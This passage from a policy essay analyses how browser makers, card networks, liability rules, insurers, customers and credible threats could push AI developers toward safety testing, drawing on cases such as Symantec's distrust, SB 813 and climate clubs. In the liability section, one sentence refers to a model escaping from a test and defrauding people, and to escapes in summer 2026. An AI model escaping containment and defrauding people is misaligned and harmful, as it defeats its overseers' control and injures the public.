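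Websites could also switch suppliers, because one company's certificate does nearly the same job as another's, although some older devices recognise only the oldest companies. Browser makers could therefore punish a supplier without taking its customers offline for good. The supplier's size still affected how quickly they could act. Removing Symantec, the larger supplier, took 19 months from the first proposal to Chrome 70, more than four times the notice that Entrust got.

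Finally, very few firms had to agree. Gerv (2017), writing for Mozilla, expected the final terms to come from a "3-way conversation between Symantec, Google and Mozilla". Mozilla could have chosen an earlier date than Google's, but it would then have been the first to break websites. Gerv therefore made Google's date the default unless Mozilla decided otherwise by the end of July.

### Power without much supervision

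The main objection to this arrangement is that a small number of firms control it. Google requires a certificate company in Chrome to provide users with value that exceeds the risk of including it, which leaves Google a lot of discretion. In Entrust's case, Google pointed to six years of failures and gave its "opinion" that continued trust was no longer justified, but didn't identify which failure was decisive. Competition law may also limit what browser makers can do if they coordinate.

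Website owners objected to bearing the consequences of someone else's mistakes. In the discussion of Google's Symantec proposal, one called them "innocent bystanders" and asked why Google didn't just make Symantec repeat its checks properly. Google acknowledged the disruption, but argued that website owners are also harmed if a company might issue certificates for their addresses without permission. It had considered warnings that started mild and grew more serious over time, but rejected them because people's private data would have remained at risk in the meantime. These are good answers for Symantec, but they are less convincing for Entrust's missing links, where the case for removal rested on the company's repeated failure to keep promises.

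Google also published the Symantec proposal for comment to make its decision more open, and later changed the plan. But it warned that it might not seek comment again, because some incidents need an immediate response. Mozilla routinely discusses certificate companies in public. In its discussion of Entrust, one participant said that the market should punish the company. Another, Mike Shaver, replied that Mozilla existed partly to protect users from where the market might lead.

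Google also had a possible conflict of interest because it was starting its own certificate business in 2017. Users raised this in a Let's Encrypt forum thread started by sahsanu, in *[OffTopic] Intent to Deprecate and Remove*. Google's certificates also depended on GeoTrust, a Symantec brand, and Google's final plan spared a few issuers that had separate management and audits. A participant in the earlier discussion had described Apple's and Google's issuers as exempt. Sparing an issuer that passes its own audit is defensible, but Google appeared to benefit from the exception it made.

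The best evidence against a commercial motive is that Mozilla, which doesn't sell certificates, reached the same conclusion about both companies. Their certificate businesses also went to DigiCert and Sectigo, not to Google. Google still had a conflict of interest, but these facts make it hard to argue that it invented the problems.

### Possible enforcers for AI

AI developers also depend on other companies to reach their customers. App stores distribute their apps, cloud providers rent them computers and sell access to their models, and sites such as Hugging Face host the weights of open models. Any of these could demand a safety test or report. The table compares them with browsers on the four conditions that helped Google.

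| Condition | App stores | Cloud providers | Model-hosting sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations are visible | Missing paperwork is; poor testing is not | Much the same, unless the provider tests the model itself | Better, because anyone can download and test the model |
| Exclusion is quick and complete | Quick, but people can still use the developer's website | Quick for models on the provider's servers | Quick for new downloads; existing copies remain |
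| Users can move to another supplier | Often | Yes, but businesses may have to rebuild and retest products | Often |
| Few firms have to agree | Yes, for phones | Yes, for the largest models | No, because developers can post files elsewhere |

Cloud providers probably have the most power over frontier developers, which need enormous amounts of computing to train and run their models. But cloud providers also have the worst conflicts of interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. A cloud provider that excluded a rival's model would face the same suspicion Google did, with much more money at stake. One that had invested in a developer might be reluctant to exclude that developer's models.

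Amazon did test Fable 5 in June 2026, but it was the Commerce Department that restricted the model.

Huawei's app store is the closest AI counterpart to Chrome, because it checks that apps have the filing China requires, just as Chrome checks that certificates have a receipt from a public log. However, Huawei is enforcing a government's rule, while Google imposed its own.

Another store or cloud provider could copy the method for frontier models by asking for a signed receipt from a regulator or auditor, showing that the developer had submitted a test report for that version of the model. Checking the receipt would take a fraction of a second and require no expertise in AI. This would make a reporting rule such as California's fairly easy to enforce.

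A testing rule would be much harder, because a receipt shows only that a report exists. Google could tell immediately that the certificate for google.com was wrong, because Google had never requested it. But to check a report's claim that a model can't help build a weapon, a reader would have to repeat the tests, and doing that properly on a closed model would require the developer's permission.

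## Liability, insurance and customers as sources of pressure

Browser makers shut out certificate companies that broke their rules, but Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks got American shops to adopt chip technology without excluding any of them. The networks set a deadline of 1 October 2015, after which a shop that couldn't read chips had to pay for some of the fraud at its own tills.

### The card networks' date

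The data on a magnetic stripe doesn't change, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which makes a copy useless. But the chip only helps if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that reads it.

Suppose a thief copies the stripe of a chip card and uses the counterfeit to buy $400 headphones from a shop whose terminal reads only stripes. On 30 September 2015, the bank that issued the real card would normally have borne the loss, but a day later the shop would have. The bank would still have paid if the shop had installed a chip terminal or if the real card had not yet been given a chip.

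No law required shops to upgrade, and they could go on accepting magnetic-stripe cards. The pressure to upgrade was strongest where there was the most fraud to prevent. A shop that lost $1,200 a year to counterfeit cards would recover the price of a $500 terminal in five months, while a café selling $4 coffees attracted few counterfeiters and could sensibly wait.

Visa counted about 390,000 American shops that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and more than three million, roughly two thirds of all shops, by the end of 2018. It also reported that counterfeit fraud fell by about three quarters over three years at shops that had upgraded.

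Chips don't protect purchases where the customer types a card number into a website, and some of the fraud moved to those purchases. The Federal Reserve estimates that fraud on in-person card payments fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was also growing, so thieves changing their methods explain only part of that rise.

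The card networks gave petrol stations a later deadline, October 2017, because upgrading a pump costs far more than replacing a terminal on a counter. They then moved it to October 2020, citing shortages of equipment and approved software, and again to April 2021 because of the pandemic. Until then, the banks kept covering losses from counterfeit cards used at old pumps, so station owners had little reason to hurry.

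The card networks could apply the rule easily because their own records showed whether a card had a chip and whether the terminal could read it, so nobody had to prove that a shop had been careless. But when someone uses an AI model to cause harm, a court may have to decide years later whether the developer took reasonable care, and there is no agreed list of what reasonable care includes.

### Protection in exchange for certification

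One proposal would let developers escape that uncertainty by submitting to outside checks. Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, set it out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It concerns tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, and it would work in these steps:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
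2. Each body publishes safety and security standards. A developer can choose a body and ask it for certification.
3. The body audits the developer once a year.
4. While certified, the developer is protected from tort lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses the protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body withdraws its certificate.

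The protection covers only misuse by others. People could still sue the developer if a model escaped from a test and defrauded them, a scenario Ball imagined a year before the escapes of summer 2026.

Ball's main argument is that AI resembles the telephone network or the electricity supply. A fraudster's victims can't sue the phone company, because a technology with so many uses can be misused in endless ways, and no firm could pay for all the harm. He adds that lawyers tend to sue whichever company has the most money, and that only about half of what defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims.

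AI developers have more control over misuse than power companies do, which weakens the comparison with electricity. A power company can't tell whether a customer is using its electricity to commit fraud, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse some requests and can watch for patterns of abuse. That control is a reason to keep developers partly responsible for misuse. Ball allows for a compromise in which the liability protection would stop above a set level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage.

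In the condition C ≤ B + p × L, the protection counts as a benefit B reserved for adopters, and its value depends on how much developers expect to lose in lawsuits. Suppose a developer sees a 2% chance each year of losing a $1 billion case over misuse. Full protection is then worth $20 million a year. If the developer thinks courts will reject nearly all such cases and puts the chance at 0.1%, protection is worth only $1 million a year, which may not cover the cost of the audit.

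According to an article in The Dispatch, private governance of this kind works only if liability is unpleasant enough that developers will join to avoid it, so reforming liability law for everyone weakens their reason to join.

### What California's legislators kept

California came close to trying the idea. The first version of SB 813, a bill by state Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the attorney general approve private certifiers. It offered even broader legal protection than Ball's proposal, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

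| | Ball's proposal | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the certifiers | A government commission | The attorney general | The Government Operations Agency |
| Effect in court | Bars tort claims over misuse by others | Complete defence to claims for injury or property damage | An audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |
| Exceptions | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence | Intentional misconduct | None needed |

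The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Companies would also have had a reason not to look for problems, because those they didn't know about could not be used as evidence of intent.

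Business groups and lawyers for injured consumers both opposed the draft. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a few organisations would qualify. That gave legislators a reason to look closely at who would benefit, though it doesn't make the idea wrong.

McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could overturn with evidence. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a later version of the bill dropped the presumption too.

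Governor Gavin Newsom signed a reduced version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", but developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

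This adds little to what developers already had. The Consumer Attorneys of California had told the committee that courts could already take compliance with good standards into account. If an audit cuts the developer's chance of losing its $1 billion case from 2% to 1.8%, it is worth $2 million a year, a tenth of the value of full protection. The act, which Senator McNerney's office calls the first of its kind in the country, may make competent auditors easier to find, but it gives developers only a weak incentive to hire one.

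Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register.

AB 1405 also became weaker in the legislature. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes for a job afterwards still has a reason to be lenient. The register will not open until a year after Illinois starts requiring audits of large developers.

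### Shopping for a lenient certifier

The judiciary committee's main worry about competing certifiers was a "race to the bottom". Certifiers earn money from the developers they assess, so the one with the easiest standards may attract the most clients.

Ball anticipated this and proposed a collective penalty. If developers A and B both choose a certifier known to be lenient, and one of B's models then causes a major harm, the government can revoke the certifier's licence, and A loses its protection too. This gives developers a reason to avoid certifiers that attract careless companies.

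The reply is clever, but it relies on a government being willing to revoke the licence. If one certifier covered most of the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once. Officials might hesitate, as browser makers did with Symantec because so many websites depended on it. Giving a certifier's clients a few months to find another one would make the penalty more credible, but also milder for developers such as A.

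The collective penalty also comes only after someone is harmed. Ball's plan includes regular government audits of the certifiers, which could catch a lax one earlier if the auditors had enough skill and staff. But the committee doubted that California's attorney general could monitor them that closely.

### When insurers impose safety rules

An insurer that must pay for accidents has its own reason to prevent them. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, for example, many insurers began refusing cyber insurance to businesses whose staff could log in with only a password. But insurance can also create what economists call moral hazard, where a company is less careful because its insurer pays when things go wrong.

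In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes a two-part test for when the good effect outweighs the bad one. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer, though he says the company did not fund the research.

Insurance can make a company more careful only if the company would otherwise take too little care. The clearest reason for this is that the company could not pay for the worst harm it might cause. Other reasons include a race for customers, overconfident founders and an expectation of a government bailout.

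The insurer must also be able to change what the company does. It can inspect the company, charge more for risky conduct, make it pay part of each loss, or refuse cover. How well this works depends on the kind of company, risk and insurer, and on how insurers compete. Critics of regulation by insurance cite insurers that charged too little to win customers, or that accepted superficial compliance.

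A hypothetical developer is worth $5 billion and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, or an average of $50 million a year. A safeguard costing $10 million a year would halve that chance.

- **Without insurance,** the developer can lose at most the $5 billion it is worth. The safeguard cuts its own expected loss from $5 million to $2.5 million, so it saves $2.5 million for $10 million and isn't worth buying.
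- **With full insurance priced by risk,** the premium falls from about $50 million to $25 million if the developer installs the safeguard. It saves $25 million for $10 million and buys it.
- **With full insurance at a flat price,** the safeguard saves the developer nothing. It now has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

The developer would not buy the insurance voluntarily, because $50 million is ten times what it expects to lose if uninsured. This is one reason Trout thinks governments would have to require cover. He concludes that insurance could do a lot to make frontier AI safer, but won't do so by default.

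He favours a narrow insurance requirement that covers catastrophes but not routine losses. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover the few leading developers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because the company would still bear the risk.

Trout wants a single insurer so that developers can't shop around, whereas Ball wants certifiers to compete because competition keeps standards affordable and encourages new methods. Trout's insurer would probably be less lenient than competing certifiers, because each member of a mutual pays for the others' accidents. But a developer it refused to cover couldn't get insurance elsewhere, and rivals who owned a share of the insurer might welcome the refusal.

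Trout studies how insurers have priced the risks of cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Nuclear insurance is closest to what he recommends. American operators insure their plants through a mutual insurer they own, and a plant's safety record affects its premiums. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the losses so that they would start again.

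Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few enough that one insurer could know them all well. But their premiums would be harder to set, because nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve fails, while nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to calculate from. If an insurer set premiums too low, it would encourage developers to be reckless, which insurance was meant to prevent.

### What insurers exclude and require

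Some American insurers have declined to cover harm from AI. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry, wrote standard clauses that insurers have been able to add to general liability policies since January 2026. These optional clauses exclude harm from generative AI. For some of its policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI.

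An insurance exclusion for AI sets no safety requirements, and since the insurer no longer pays for AI accidents, it has no reason to inspect anyone. The exclusion may still put indirect pressure on developers, because a business that must itself pay for its chatbot's mistakes has more reason to ask the developer how it tested the model.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, takes the other approach by offering insurance for AI agents tied to a standard called AIUC-1, which includes independent testing. This comes close to a shared protocol that an insurer enforces. However, it mainly addresses failures that worry businesses using agents, such as leaked data or false answers, rather than the catastrophes for which Trout thinks insurance would do the most good.

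### Will customers pay for safety?

A developer might also test its models more thoroughly because customers will pay for well-tested models. The Senate committee suggested that gaining the trust of businesses, consumers and government buyers could be enough reason for developers to seek certification, even without any legal protection.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when this would happen. In the model, one developer supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. The chatbot saves the agencies money but sometimes makes costly mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers.

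Each agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets how expensive mistakes are, and β sets how quickly training reduces them. The agency contributes k training examples and the developer contributes n. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general examples fit the agency's work less well than the agency's own.

Suppose ρ is 0.5, β is 1 and b is $200. The developer's 10,000 examples are then worth 100 of the agency's own, and mistakes cost $2 per booking. If the agency adds 100 examples, the cost falls to $1. Suppose also that training beyond that point isn't worth the agency's money. If the developer raises its total to 40,000 examples, which are worth 200, the agency stops adding any and mistakes still cost $1. In Tsoy's model, extra spending by the developer can replace customers' spending but never makes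 the final product less safe.

His main result is that competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. An agency with fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so each tries to make fewer mistakes than the others. But competition also lowers the agencies' profits, which leaves them less able to invest. Where competition is mild, making it somewhat stronger can therefore reduce total spending on safety.

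The developer tends to spend too little, because it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose $4 million of training would save ten agencies $1 million each, for a net industry gain of $6 million. If negotiations give the developer only 30% of the savings, it would earn $3 million, which is less than the training costs, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off paying it more, but each negotiates alone. A minimum safety standard can fix this, though one that is too strict may make the business unprofitable.

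Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, which are most of what frontier testing is for. It also assumes that there is only one developer, that its customers are alike and that AI doesn't drive any of them out of business. The first omission matters most here, because customers have little reason to pay for tests that mainly protect other people. A travel agency will pay to avoid embarrassing its own customers, but not to find out whether an AI model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Customers can therefore push developers to fix everyday mistakes, but something else has to deal with harm to outsiders. Trout argues, relatedly, that insurance has less to add where customers already punish unsafe products.

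### Customers with supervisors of their own

Banks are unusual customers because regulators tell them what to demand from their suppliers. Since 17 January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required that when a bank relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical function, the contract must let the bank and its supervisors inspect and audit that supplier.

That deadline bound banks and other financial firms, not AI developers. A developer can refuse such a contract without breaking the rule, but then a European bank can't use its model for critical work. For a developer that sells to many banks, losing that business could cost much more than an inspection. The Act also lets European authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. The first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

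In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on how financial firms should evaluate, test and monitor the AI they use, including AI from outside suppliers. The guidelines come closer to a common test than a right to inspect does. Firms would get 12 months to adapt once the guidelines were final. These duties, too, would fall on the financial firms, and each would have to get what it needed from the developer. A large bank may be able to insist on seeing test results, but a small one may have to accept whatever the developer already publishes.

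## What makes a deadline or threat credible

The card networks could make shops pay for fraud at almost no cost to themselves, but most threats hurt both sides when carried out. Union members who strike over a few cents an hour lose their wages, and a regulator that withdraws an AI model hurts businesses in its own market.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) explains why some threats aren't credible. A threat succeeds when its target gives in and nobody has to carry it out. If the target refuses, the threat has failed, and carrying it out only leaves the threatener worse off. A target that sees this will refuse unless the threatener has bound itself to follow through, for example by staking its reputation, signing a contract with a third party, or giving the decision to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat. No such commitment is needed when the threatener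 would carry out the threat anyway, as when a shop warns that it will cut its prices if a competitor does.

### Four tests

In the adoption condition C ≤ B + p × L, credibility is p, the chance that someone punishes a refusal. It depends on whether whoever makes the threat has the power to impose the penalty, can tell who has refused, can bear the consequences of acting, and has acted before.

The second question is why Schelling advises tying threats to visible deeds, for example by punishing people for carrying weapons rather than using them. The third follows from his main argument. The fourth matters because a threatener that expects to make more threats later has a reason to carry out this one, and its past conduct is the best guide to whether it will.

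A developer that refuses to comply is unlikely to be punished if the regulator rarely detects refusals or rarely punishes the ones it detects. If it detects half of all refusals and punishes 40% of those, the probability of punishment, p, is only 20%. A bigger fine raises the developer's loss, L, but may lower p if officials hesitate to use it. Schelling's example is the threat of jail for overtime parking, which would deter any driver who believed it, but drivers might not believe it.

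The table applies the tests to the eight cases as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Power to act | Detecting refusal | Cost of acting | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | None: no penalty in the text | Good: anyone can look for a framework | Low: critics only had to publish | Weak: bad publicity and nothing more |
| European code and AI Act | Strong: fines and withdrawal | Mixed: missing papers are obvious, poor tests are not | Moderate for fines, high for withdrawal | Thin: requests for information, no fines |
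| State laws | Moderate: fines of up to $1 million or $3 million | Mixed: hidden incidents are hard to find | Low: a fine leaves the model on sale | Too early: two of the three laws start in 2027 |
| Federal testing and the accord | Weak: both are voluntary | Weak: reviews and audits can stay secret | High: a law needs a divided Congress | None: no law has followed |
| Export-control order | Strong, though no court has tested it | Mixed: a model left online is obvious, but "cooperation" is vague | High: American users and allies lost access too | Strong: officials acted in June 2026 |
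| China's register | Strong: officials and app stores can remove a service | Good for well-known apps, weaker for small ones | Low: users have many registered alternatives | Strong: removals in 2025 and 2026 |
| Browser logging | Strong: a software update is enough | Strong: Chrome checks every certificate | Moderate: websites need time to switch | Strong: Symantec and Entrust |
| Liability (card networks) | Strong: network rules assign the loss | Strong: payment records show the terminal | Low: the loss moves from bank to shop | Good for shops, poor for petrol stations |

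Browsers' certificate-logging rules and the card networks' rules carry the most credible threats, largely because the penalties are routine. Google's browser automatically rejects a certificate that hasn't been logged, whereas officials in Brussels and Washington decide case by case, and the developer can argue with them.

Schelling warns that this kind of discretion weakens a threat, because when the time comes to decide, both sides want to avoid the damage. In 1950 the American agency in charge of Marshall Plan aid said it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it hadn't set baseline amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country had gained or lost. The European Commission's warning that developers outside its code might get more requests for information has the same weakness, because a developer that receives five requests can't tell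 how many it would have received as a signatory.

For a threat to work, developers must also believe that officials will leave them alone if they comply. The adoption condition assumes this. Suppose a developer expects officials to punish 30% of companies that refuse and 20% of those that cooperate. Cooperating then lowers its risk by only 10 percentage points. If the penalty would cost the developer $300 million, cooperating is worth $30 million to it, compared with $90 million if officials never punished companies that cooperate. This is the main weakness of the export-control threat. Anthropic had worked with federal testers for nearly two years when the order arrived, so other developers may doubt that early testing would protect them.

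### Agreements made under threat of a law

Economists have studied threats of legislation mostly in pollution policy. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a regulator that offers a polluter a voluntary agreement. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, teaching slides based on a textbook by Charles Kolstad, sets out the steps: the regulator makes an offer, the firm accepts or rejects it, and if there is no agreement, the legislature passes a law with some probability.

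A developer accepts voluntary measures if they cost no more than the law would, multiplied by the law's chance of passing. If the law would cost the developer $100 million and has a 40% chance of passing, refusing costs $40 million on average, so the developer accepts measures costing up to that amount. At a 10% chance, the limit falls to $10 million.

Voluntary measures may achieve more for the same money, because the firm can choose its own methods. Suppose the law would require ten rounds of tests at $10 million each, and the developer could run equally good tests its own way for $5 million each. It would agree to up to eight rounds if the law had a 40% chance of passing, and up to two if the chance were 10%. The regulator, in turn, won't accept an agreement that does less good than waiting for the uncertain law. Segerson and Miceli show that with a single firm, some agreement always leaves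 both sides better off. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the ideal level of protection, though this isn't guaranteed.

These results assume that signing stops the law, but a White House accord can't bind Congress. If signing only lowers the chance of a law from 40% to 30%, the developer's limit falls from $40 million to $10 million, unless the voluntary work saves it money if the law passes.

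Segerson and Miceli found that an agreement is less likely with several firms, since each may rely on the others to prevent the law. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models a government that explicitly threatens a tax if an industry misses a joint target. Some firms still have reason to take part, because the industry would miss the target and face the tax if one of them left. The White House accord has no joint target, so no signatory can know whether its own failure would bring on a law.

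### When the law is stalled

If a law has little chance of passing, the model predicts agreements that require little. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) describes how this happened in American climate policy. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax. An alliance of about 1,400 lobbying groups fought the plan, which faced defeat in the Senate, and the White House withdrew it.

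That October the administration published a climate plan based on subsidies and voluntary programmes. The plan was meant to bring greenhouse gas emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000, but it failed. Johnson & Johnson joined several of the programmes, mainly for practical help such as software and free technical advice. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency told Lyon and Maxwell that they typically used voluntary agreements when they had no legal power to demand more. None of the officials mentioned a threat of regulation as important.

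An agreement signed while legislation is stalled will therefore probably contain things that companies would do for modest help or good publicity. The White House accord of September 2026 fits this description.

A stricter bill can be a weaker threat. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the more a tax would cost an industry, the harder the industry fights it and the less likely it is to pass. If doubling a law's cost to a developer from $100 million to $200 million cuts its chance of passing from 40% to 15%, the most the developer would spend to avoid it falls from $40 million to $30 million.

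A legislature could get around this problem by passing a law that takes effect only if companies miss a stated target by a stated date. Companies that ignored the target would face a near-certain penalty. Such a law might be easier to pass than an ordinary one because companies could avoid it by meeting the target, but Congress would still have to pass it.

### When adoption depends on others

Developers also consider what other developers do. Suppose six of them are considering a protocol that becomes more attractive as more of them adopt it, perhaps because customers start to expect it and evaluators get cheaper. Each developer's net gain from adopting, in millions of dollars, is 4k − 10, where k is the number of other developers that adopt.

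| Others that adopt (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain from adopting | −10 | −6 | −2 | +2 | +6 | +10 |

A government that invites these six developers one at a time to adopt the rules will probably fail. The first would lose $10 million by accepting, so it declines, and the next is in the same position. Yet if all six adopted the rules, each would gain $10 million.

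An agreement that binds nobody until four developers have signed solves this by making it safe to sign. Once four have signed, each gains $2 million because three others have also joined. The fifth to join gains $6 million and the sixth $10 million. The threshold has to be chosen carefully. With a threshold of three, the signatories would each lose $2 million until a fourth joined, and with a threshold of six, any one developer could block the agreement.

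This works only if adopting becomes worthwhile once enough others have done it. In the earlier example of two developers, each earned more by skipping the tests even when its rival tested. A minimum number of signatories could get such an agreement started, but it would also need a penalty because everyone would still have a reason to cheat. A common format for incident reports probably becomes more worthwhile as others adopt it, while expensive testing before release is probably closer to the two-developer example.

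### Treaties and clubs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used both a threshold and a penalty. It was due to take effect on 1 January 1989 if eleven states had ratified it by then. It also banned trade between members and non-members. *An International Climate Success Story*, by the advocacy group Climate Leadership Council, points out that this ban took away the competitive advantage of staying out.

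In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) argues that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. If it punishes only members that break the rules, a country can avoid the punishment by never joining. But he doubts that trade restrictions strong enough to force countries into a broad climate treaty would be credible or legitimate. He recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases instead. For AI, that might mean separate agreements on incident reports, security and outside testing, so that a dispute over testing wouldn't hold up the rest.

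*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) explains why voluntary coalitions tend to stay small. As a coalition grows, each member must do more, and leaving becomes more tempting. In a simple version of the paper's model, ten identical countries split into five pairs, and their average carbon price is only a fifth of the efficient level.

His solution is a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from outsiders. He works through the American decision, assuming that the other rich countries have joined and the agreed price is $25 per ton:

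- **With no tariff,** the United States loses $1.2 billion a year by joining and gains $7 billion by staying out and enjoying other countries' efforts. It is $8.2 billion better off outside.
- **With a 4% tariff,** it gains $35.5 billion by joining, mostly from trade, and loses $8.6 billion by staying out. It is $44.1 billion better off inside.

In Nordhaus's simulations, no region joins a climate club that has no tariff. The tariff is credible because it benefits the countries that impose it, whereas most sanctions hurt both sides. This assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and Nordhaus would change trade law to forbid retaliation.

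Even the club fails if it demands too much. At a carbon price of $100 per ton, most countries would rather pay the tariff than join, except at the highest tariff rates tested. With fewer members, the tariff also covers less of an outsider's trade, which makes staying out cheaper. More recent work supports the basic idea. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Lashkaripour (2025) reports that a climate club could achieve 33% to 68% of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would, compared with 3.4% for border carbon taxes that aren't used as a penalty.

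A threat to exclude an AI model is harder to make credible than a threat to impose a tariff, because exclusion raises no money and deprives customers of a product they want. A government can more credibly threaten not to buy from a developer that hasn't submitted to testing, if a tested rival sells something nearly as good. Nordhaus's $100 case also suggests that developers may give up a contract if following the protocol costs more than the contract is worth.

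### Models of AI safety pledges

A few researchers have formally modeled AI developers that can promise to be careful. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes two developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer works either safely, which costs extra, or unsafely, which is faster. A winner that worked unsafely risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

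In their standard settings, the prize is worth 10,000 points, the race lasts about 100 rounds, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of disaster is 60%, their formulas give the first developer these average payoffs per round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

At this speed, the developers face another prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range they tend to choose safety without any pressure, and below it they earn more if both take the risk.

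Han and colleagues then let the developers pledge to work safely before the race, but the pledge counts only if both agree. If a developer pledges and cheats, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down as punishment. A developer that openly refuses to pledge faces no penalty, but rivals that would have kept a pledge then work unsafely too, so it can't exploit their caution. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns the most.

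Pledges generally produced more safe behaviour than punishment without pledges in the range where the dilemma arises. When the risk was low, they did not discourage risk-taking that is beneficial in the model. If punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers made the pledge and broke it. Punishment by an institution gave similar results, though a weaker penalty worked less well in the range where it was most needed.

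The model leaves out most of what worries governments. In it, a disaster harms only the developer that caused it, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as a risk worth taking. If the model included the victims, far fewer races would be worth the risk. It also assumes that cheating is visible, which is optimistic for AI testing. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) acknowledges another limitation, that this line of research treats developers as either safe or unsafe. The model therefore can't represent a company that signs a pledge and then tests superficially.

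### Postponed and impossible dates

When a regulator postpones a deadline, companies have less reason to believe the next one. Suppose a developer thinks its regulator is equally likely to be firm or soft. A firm regulator keeps 90% of its deadlines and a soft one keeps 30%, so the developer sees a 60% chance that the first deadline will hold. If the regulator postpones it, the developer concludes that the regulator is probably soft, and by Bayes' rule the chance it assigns to the next deadline holding drops to about 38%.

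A good reason for a delay can protect a regulator's credibility. If technical standards are missing and even a firm regulator would have waited, the postponement doesn't show whether this regulator is firm. Schelling similarly argues that a concession in bargaining needs an excuse that the other side finds persuasive. The European Union had such an excuse for delaying its rules on high-risk systems.

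Companies can also create an excuse for postponement themselves. Schelling describes an agency that spends its annual budget early so that the government has little choice but to provide more. An industry that arrives at a deadline unprepared puts a regulator in much the same position, since punishing every company at once would be too disruptive. Companies that expect a postponement have less reason to prepare, which makes the postponement more likely. A regulator can resist this by checking progress well before the deadline and granting extensions only to companies that can show they have tried to meet it.

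A deadline that developers cannot meet lacks credibility from the start. If a proper round of outside tests takes nine months and the law allows three, even a willing developer will miss the deadline. The regulator would then have to punish the whole industry, which nobody expects it to do. Careful developers also lose their reason to hurry, because they will be late anyway. An exception is when a company can comply by stopping the regulated activity. The June export order gave Anthropic no time to check its users' nationality, but the company could comply by switching its models off.

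### Stages and automatic penalties

Schelling proposes dividing a threat that is too large to be believed into smaller ones. A recipient of foreign aid may not believe a donor that threatens to end all aid over a misuse of funds, but will probably believe one that threatens to cut it slightly after each misuse. The donor loses little by carrying out the first small penalty, and the recipient learns to expect the second.

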